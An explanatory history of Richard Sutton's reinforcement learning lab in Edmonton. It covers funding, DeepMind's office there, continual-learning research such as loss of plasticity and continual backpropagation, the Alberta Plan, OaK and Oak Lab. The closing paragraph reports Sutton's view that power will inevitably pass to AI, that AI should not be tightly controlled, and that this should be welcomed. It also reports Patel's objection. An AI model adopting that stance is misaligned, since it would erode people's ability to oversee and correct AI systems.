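By March 2016 the program had about 73 members, 47 of them graduate students, up from about 50 and 32 five years earlier. Its five faculty members were Sutton, Bowling, Schuurmans, Csaba Szepesvári and Patrick Pilarski, a former postdoctoral fellow in the program. Sutton (2015), in *AITF Annual Report 2015*, described Pilarski's appointment in the Department of Medicine as the "budding off" of a new laboratory, with 800 square feet of its own.

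Much of the research the program published in this period was not Sutton's. Of the 32 journal and main conference papers that the program counted for the year to March 2016, Szepesvári's name is on 15 and Sutton's is on three. Paper counts are a crude measure, and Sutton was also writing a second edition of his textbook that year. But anyone who judged Edmonton by its conference papers would have seen much more of Szepesvári's theory than of Sutton's work on prediction.

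Alberta's government kept paying throughout. Brown puts the province's support for Sutton's chair at $8.8 million from 2003 to 2018, or about $590,000 a year, close to the original grant's $600,000 a year. The agency responsible changed during that time. Amii received more than $35 million between 2002 and Sutton's election to the Royal Society in 2021. Companies contributed much less; DeepMind, for example, gave the lab $250,000 in 2015.

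### DeepMind's Edmonton office, 2017 to 2023

DeepMind announced on 5 July 2017 that it would open a research office in Edmonton, its first outside Britain. Sutton had become the company's first adviser in 2010. By the time of the announcement, DeepMind had hired nearly a dozen University of Alberta graduates and was helping to fund doctoral students at the university. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski led the office and kept their professorships. White came back from Indiana University to join them.

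The other six founding researchers were co-authors of DeepStack, a poker program from Bowling's side of the department. In *Why DeepMind Alberta won't be part of Google's AI future*, Snyder and Hemmadi (2023) describe it as better than most professionals at Texas hold 'em. So seven of the first ten people in DeepMind's Edmonton office, counting Bowling, had worked on computer poker.

The office grew to 27 people. Some worked under Sutton on the foundations of reinforcement learning, and others under Bowling on programs that could master more kinds of games. Sutton found the conditions excellent in some ways, with better pay, more resources and fewer distractions than at a university. In a 2021 interview he said that DeepMind understood how long basic research takes. After the office closed, he told Hemmadi that the company had never pressed him for commercial results, but that he had failed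 to persuade its leaders to work on continual learning and had found careful research difficult amid "the hype and the buzz".

Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023. Staff in Edmonton learned the following Monday that their office would close, and the company confirmed it publicly on 24 January. DeepMind offered the researchers jobs at its other sites. A spokesperson said the Edmonton office cost more to run because it was the only DeepMind office in a building Google did not own (it occupied half a floor of the Amii building). According to CTV News' *Alphabet to close Edmonton office of AI subsidiary DeepMind*, Edmonton was also the only international site DeepMind managed directly.

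That reason explains why the company closed Edmonton and kept Montreal and Toronto, but not why the Edmonton research wasn't worth the extra cost. Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, suggested to Snyder and Hemmadi that Google may have needed to concentrate on large language models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though he warned that he was speculating from outside. The timing fits, and the Edmonton office did not work on language models. Tanner, who had finally joined DeepMind after it opened in Edmonton, had drafted a proposal to study how reinforcement learning could improve language models, but the closure ended it. Leading companies now use reinforcement learning for that purpose.

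On Twitter, Sutton blamed the closure on layoffs and a looming recession, and said that he, Bowling and Pilarski would stay in Alberta. A week later he told Snyder (2023), in *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google’s DeepMind*, that the decision was "really worse for them than it is for us" because the researchers were now free to choose their own direction.

Events have partly supported him. Almost all the former staff were still in Edmonton in September 2025, according to Hemmadi. Tanner and Alex Kearney had co-founded Artificial Agency, which makes AI tools for game developers and had 25 employees. White had co-founded RL Core Technologies with Martha White, another Alberta professor, and Alden Christianson, to automate water treatment plants and other industrial sites. Amii and the university had also hired some of the researchers, helped by $30 million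 for 20 new faculty positions, which Amii announced in the week of Sutton's interview. But the city lost a well-funded industrial lab that did basic research. Even Linke, whose job includes promoting the region, called the closure a "brand hit" for it.

### How much of the credit is Sutton's

Jonathan Schaeffer told the University of Alberta's magazine that DeepMind would "probably not" have come to Edmonton without Sutton, since it could have gone to Stanford or Carnegie Mellon. As dean of science, Schaeffer had reason to celebrate a risky appointment that had succeeded, but by crediting Sutton he also took less credit for Edmonton's reputation than he could have claimed. When DeepMind chose Edmonton, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, cited both the company's relationship with Sutton and the university's computing science program.

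The second reason covers a lot of work that Sutton did not do. Schaeffer's games research and the provincial machine learning centre were there before Sutton arrived. Bowling arrived the same year and built a poker group with an international reputation. The group helped found an annual competition for poker programs in 2006, and two years later its program Polaris beat leading human players in Las Vegas.

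In January 2015 the group announced that it had essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold 'em. Its program had practised by counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that keeps a running total of how much better each other action would have done and shifts play towards the actions with the highest totals. The computation, which did not depend on TD learning, took 68 days on 200 machines. By Sutton's account, a person who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day for 70 years (about 61 million hands) could not distinguish the result from perfect play.

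People sometimes credit Sutton with such work because he is the best-known name. Edify, an Edmonton magazine, wrote in 2025 that research by his university team had contributed to AI's victories in checkers, chess and Go. The checkers program was Schaeffer's Chinook, which predates Sutton's arrival.

His colleagues' achievements, however, depended partly on him. Bowling told Brown that Sutton had shared his funding with the people around him, and that Bowling himself would be a different researcher if the two had not arrived together. Szepesvári joined the university after a search by Sutton's program. It seems likely that without Sutton, Edmonton would still have been a leading centre for game-playing programs, as it was in 2002, but that few people would have associated it with reinforcement learning. DeepMind would then have had much less reason to choose it. With Sutton but without the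 others, the lab would have been far smaller, and DeepMind would have had to find most of its Edmonton office's first ten researchers elsewhere.

### The Turing Award and the lab in 2026

On 5 March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery named Sutton and Andrew Barto winners of the 2024 Turing Award, a $1 million prize often called the Nobel Prize of computing. Sutton said he was "kind of stunned", as Snyder reported in *Edmonton AI pioneer Richard Sutton wins Turing Award* (2025). The award made Edmonton the home of a Turing laureate, but it honoured work the two men had begun in Massachusetts in the early 1980s. Their main algorithms and the first edition of their textbook were at least five years old when Sutton moved to Canada.

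By then Sutton no longer ran the lab alone. Snyder and Hemmadi date the change to shortly after DeepMind arrived in 2017. White, Sutton's former master's student, is now a principal investigator of RLAI and director of Amii, according to his university home page, *Adam White*. Amii's profiles from late 2024 also list Sutton and Matthew Taylor (in *Matt Taylor*) as principal investigators of RLAI. Taylor also directs the university's Intelligent Robot Learning Lab. In 2025 Amii listed Pilarski as a principal researcher at RLAI. Bowling's University of Alberta page lists him as a principal investigator too, but it still uses Amii's old name, so it may be out of date.

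In June 2026, RLAI's *About Us* page stated the lab's aims in almost the same words Sutton had used in 2011. They were to remove some of the limits on the use of reinforcement learning and to develop it as a model of intelligence that could approach human abilities. Go had replaced backgammon in the list of successful applications.

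## Continual learning, the Alberta Plan and Oak Lab, 2018 to 2026

The lab's stated aims changed little, but its research turned increasingly to continual learning, in which a system keeps learning for as long as it runs, with no separate training phase. The lab's robots had learned this way since 2011, using linear predictions. Developers train most neural networks on a large body of data, then freeze the weights before anyone uses them. Sutton, who told Sequoia Capital that "all learning is continual," finds this arrangement strange.

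### The big world hypothesis

His main argument is the big world hypothesis, developed with his student Khurram Javed, that the world is always far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Javed pointed out that two of the largest AI systems on Earth could not fully model each other, because each would be as complex as the other. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and it does best to fit them to the part of the world it is in and change them when it moves on. In the podcast interview *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel brought up the example of a new employee, and Sutton used the hypothesis to explain it. People become useful in a job by learning about particular clients and colleagues, which nobody could have taught them in advance.

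Sonya Huang, who interviewed the two men for Sequoia Capital, objected that some self-driving car companies train their systems mostly in simulation and only adjust them afterwards. Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it, and that an agent with its own learned model could do this itself. His reply does not rule out that simulation works well for companies that can afford the engineers, so the hypothesis is a stronger argument about cost and scale than about what is possible.

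The big world hypothesis is also hard to test as stated. Researchers have often made it precise by capping the agent's capacity, but the caps can be arbitrary and can hide the benefits of a larger agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposed a setting without such caps. The agent is part of the environment, which constrains it however much capacity it has.

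### Loss of plasticity

A neural network that has to keep learning faces two separate problems. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples ruins what the network learned from old ones. The other is loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn new things after long training, even if it remembers every old task.

Shibhansh Dohare and Parash Rahman wrote Alberta master's theses on related questions in 2020. In 2024 they published a large study of the second problem, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, in *Nature* with Sutton, Rupam Mahmood, Hernandez-Garcia and one other researcher. Its main test used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The researchers paired up 1,000 classes of image, so that one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task the network went through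 1,200 small training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. Between tasks, the researchers reset only the weights leading into the network's two output units. The tasks did not get harder over time, so a fall in accuracy would mean that the network was getting worse at learning.

On early tasks the networks classified up to 88 percent of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task they did only about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixel values, so their extra layers gave almost no advantage. The linear network could not decline in this test because resetting its output weights resets the whole network. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported 89 percent accuracy on an early task and 77 percent on the 2,000th, which means the error rate roughly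 doubled. Guessing would give 50 percent.

The decline appeared across many network designs and settings, and one of the researchers reproduced the ImageNet result independently to rule out a programming error. In a second test, they gave an 18-layer network five new image classes at a time, up to 100, while still training it on the old ones so that forgetting would not affect the result. At first this network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes its accuracy began to fall relative to the other network's, and by the end it was 5 percent lower.

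The reinforcement learning test used a simulated ant-like robot that had to move forward quickly without wasting effort. Every 2 million steps the researchers changed the friction of the floor, so the robot had to learn to walk again. PPO, the standard algorithm they tested, did well until the first change and then worse after each one. It also failed when the friction stayed the same. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. A robot needs plasticity even when its environment doesn't change, because the data it learns from change whenever its behaviour does.

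### Continual backpropagation

Many of the neuron-like units in the failing networks had gone dormant or duplicated one another. Training normally begins with small random weights, which give the network a variety of units. Dohare and colleagues concluded that long training uses up this variety. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, continually restores a little of it.

The algorithm starts each update in the usual way. The network makes a prediction, and backpropagation works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it. Then the program updates a score for every hidden unit, called its utility:

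u ← ηu + (1 − η)|h| Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output, and the sum adds the absolute values of its outgoing weights. η, which was set to 0.99, makes the utility a running average. Suppose a unit has a utility of 0.1, an output of 0.5, and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4. Its current contribution is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so its new utility is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.102. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if its outgoing weights are small.

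Next the program decides whether to replace a unit. Only units above a minimum age, such as 1,000 updates, are eligible. At each update the program multiplies the number of eligible units in a layer by a replacement rate and adds the result to a counter. When the counter passes 1, the program resets the eligible unit with the lowest utility and subtracts 1 from the counter. With 512 eligible units and a rate of 0.00001, the counter grows by 0.00512 per update, so the program resets a unit about every 200 updates.

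The program gives the reset unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The unit therefore has no effect on the network's predictions until training changes its outgoing weights. Its utility also starts at zero, so without the minimum age, the program would keep replacing the same unit.

Continual backpropagation gave the best results on the ImageNet tasks and removed the loss of plasticity entirely in the 100-class test. L2 regularisation, an old technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, also kept networks improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. According to the *Nature* abstract, only algorithms that continually inject diversity maintain plasticity indefinitely. This claim is too strong for the study's own results, because L2 regularisation injects no diversity. L2 regularisation did less well on the robot with constant friction,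 where it left the weights too small for the robot to commit to good behaviour. Continual backpropagation also needed a little L2 regularisation in the robot tests, because its results otherwise depended heavily on the settings. Keeping the weights small therefore seems to help, and injecting diversity seems to help further.

*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) proposes a different remedy, which is to change the network's units. It reports that networks made only of linear layers do not lose plasticity, no matter how many layers they have, but they can represent only linear relationships. The proposed units pass their input through both a sine and a cosine, so that the network can represent complicated functions while still learning somewhat like a linear one.

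The researchers in the *Nature* study did not test for plasticity loss in a large language model. A systematic study takes thousands of times as much computation as training one network, and training a large language model once already costs millions of dollars. The researchers also noted that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks, so a company that updates a model only a few times might never see it.

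Continual backpropagation does little to prevent forgetting beyond protecting the units that the network uses most. To address forgetting, Sutton wants the program to learn a separate step size for each weight, so that new examples barely change the weights that hold old knowledge. He told Sequoia Capital that forgetting was "totally curable" this way, but said that combining the two ideas well was work for the next couple of years.

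### The Alberta Plan

These experiments belong to a larger program. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) laid out their groups' plans for the next five to ten years in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*. They wanted agents that start out simple and become complex only through long contact with a complex world. The agents would learn from ordinary experience, without special training sets or human labels. The researchers also adopted a principle they called temporal uniformity, which requires the agent to do everything, including learning, planning and inventing new features, on every time step.

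Their agent has four parts. Perception turns past experience into a summary of the current situation. Policies choose actions. Value functions predict reward and, as in the lab's earlier general value functions, other signals too. The transition model predicts the situation and reward that will follow an action. To plan, the agent uses this model to predict the results of possible actions, evaluates them with its value functions and adjusts its policies. Planning runs in the background because the agent has to act on time, even if planning is unfinished. The three authors considered perception perhaps the least understood part.

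The plan's twelve steps lead from separate abilities to complete systems. Step 1 is continual supervised learning with fixed features, and in step 2 the system also invents new ones. Steps 3 to 6 apply the results to predicting and acting, including in tasks that never end, where the goal is the highest average reward. Steps 7 and 9 deal with planning. Step 8 is a first complete prototype, whose model looks only one time step ahead. The Alberta Plan says this prototype will be "perhaps not all that impressive". Step 10 introduces skills that last many time steps, and step 11 is the OaK architecture. In step 12 an agent helps a person or another agent to think and decide better.

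Step 1 illustrates their method of taking each difficulty in its simplest form. A linear predictor has to follow a target that drifts over time, using the update

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ(y* − y)xᵢ

where y* is the right answer, y is the prediction and xᵢ is one feature, rescaled to a standard range. Each feature has its own step size αᵢ. The program should learn to make it large for features that matter and small for those that don't. Sutton had published an algorithm for this, IDBD, in 1992, and thirty years later he still thought the problem worth the first place on the list.

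### OaK

OaK stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until you reach a door. Knowledge here means what the agent has learned about where its options lead.

*The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of Sutton's 2025 NeurIPS talk, describes a progression of five steps. For example, a robot that has learned to recognise bright light might first construct a feature, "bright light nearby". It would then set itself the subproblem of getting that feature to a high value, and learn an option that solves it. Next it would learn a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way. Finally, it would plan with the model, treating "go to the light" as a single move instead of hundreds of motor commands.

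The subproblem keeps the robot's ordinary rewards and adds a bonus for stopping when the feature is high, so the robot should not damage itself to reach a lamp. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks*, Sutton, Machado, Holland and colleagues (2022) carried out the steps from subproblem to planning in sequence. In OaK all the steps would run at once, and the agent would keep checking which features, options and models were useful. If a model never helped with planning, the agent would eventually drop it along with its option and subproblem, and try a new feature. New features could build on old ones, forming increasingly abstract concepts. This is Sutton's proposed answer to the question Horde left open of how a machine should choose and combine its predictions.

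Much of OaK does not exist yet. The blogger galtay, summarising the 2025 version of the talk, recorded how Sutton graded OaK's eight processes. Some "seem done", others would be done if continual deep learning worked, and for others he had "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". In May 2026 Sutton told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that reliable continual learning was still missing and that this was the main reason he could not show large-scale examples, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

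Sutton went further on the Sequoia Capital podcast, saying that no existing AI system learns a model and then plans with it. DeepMind's MuZero is a counterexample, because it learned models of board games and Atari games and used them to search ahead. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovers for itself, which is easier to defend.

Another criticism is that OaK conflicts with Sutton's own principles. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that general methods that use growing computing power always end up beating methods that rely on human knowledge. Jake Beck, interviewed by TalkRL outside the lecture hall in 2025, found it odd that Sutton had warned against building in structure and then proposed so much of it. OaK has no built-in knowledge of any particular world, so it follows the essay's principle in the sense Sutton cares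 about most. But its options and subproblems are still a designer's theory of how a mind should work, and only results can show whether they help.

### Openmind, Keen Technologies and Oak Lab

The Alberta Plan had been based partly at DeepMind's Edmonton office. Four months after the office closed, Sutton announced a non-profit to continue the plan, as Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reported. The non-profit became the Openmind Research Institute. The Logic's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research* described it as an open-source research organisation that would launch that October. Sutton also went to work for Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by the programmer John Carmack, where Javed joined him.

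On 13 July 2026 the two men announced that they were leaving Keen to start Oak Lab. Sutton praised Carmack and said both companies believed in reinforcement learning, but he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas" (Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026). According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026), Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters, or adjustable weights, that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

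Javed told Sequoia Capital that this was impossible with current technology, since just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thought it could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton argued that computers double in efficiency every 18 months and so improve a hundredfold in ten years, which would cut an agent's power needs from 2,000 watts to 20. The same rate gives only a tenfold gain in five years. Javed believed that the right algorithm could already run on less than 2,000 watts, but he and Sutton have not demonstrated one. They planned to start with a few people who already shared their ideas, and Javed expected results to get worse before they got better.

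Sutton appears to have kept his university post. The Tech called him a current professor in May 2026, and the July announcement concerned only his job at Keen. Zhong (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site IT168 two days after the announcement, still described him as an Alberta professor.

### The dispute over language models

Oak Lab is a bet against large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Sutton considers them a great scientific advance in the use of language, but he estimates that language use is about a quarter of intelligence and doesn't think they lead to the rest. In his interview with Patel, he argued that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. In his view, they also have no goal, so nothing in their experience can show whether they said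 the right thing. Because large language models depend on human text, he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

Patel objected that companies now train these models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct solutions, and that one model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because a program can work out the consequences of each step from known rules, whereas it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

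Patel's other example was programming, where a problem usually has many acceptable solutions. He said coding models had at first produced sloppy work but were getting better at finding designs that developers like. Sutton replied that nothing in the training algorithm makes a network generalise well, and that people adjust the system until it does. He thus credited the engineers for the improvement without disputing that it had happened.

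Reinforcement learning weakens Sutton's point about goals, because a model rewarded for writing a working program has a goal and a way to find out whether it succeeded, at least during training. His stronger objection is that the weights usually stop changing when training ends. There were exceptions by 2026, and Javed accepted on the Sequoia Capital podcast that the programming tool Cursor keeps updating its autocomplete model. But as he understood it, each update pools data from thousands of users or more, so one person cannot teach a private copy something specific. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that continual learning is important but adds that a whole system can have it even if the language model inside does not. The system could, for instance, keep notes and read them later. Javed answered a similar suggestion by saying that some changes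 are too deep to capture in notes. For example, people who lose their sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but they can relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. It is unclear how much ordinary work needs that kind of learning. Language models already have results in mathematics and programming, while OaK has not yet produced any at large scale.

Sutton also opposes keeping AI systems under tight control. In the Alberta Plan, he and his colleagues acknowledged that people can abuse any powerful technology, but they were convinced that more far-sighted intelligence would be good for the world overall. He told Patel that power would inevitably pass to AI or to people augmented by it, because no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will not stop at human-level intelligence, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He encouraged people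 to see this as an achievement. Patel agreed that it was likely but did not find it reassuring. He replied that people would worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis even if those Nazis were their own descendants, and that AI systems are gaining power quickly while nobody fully understands them.
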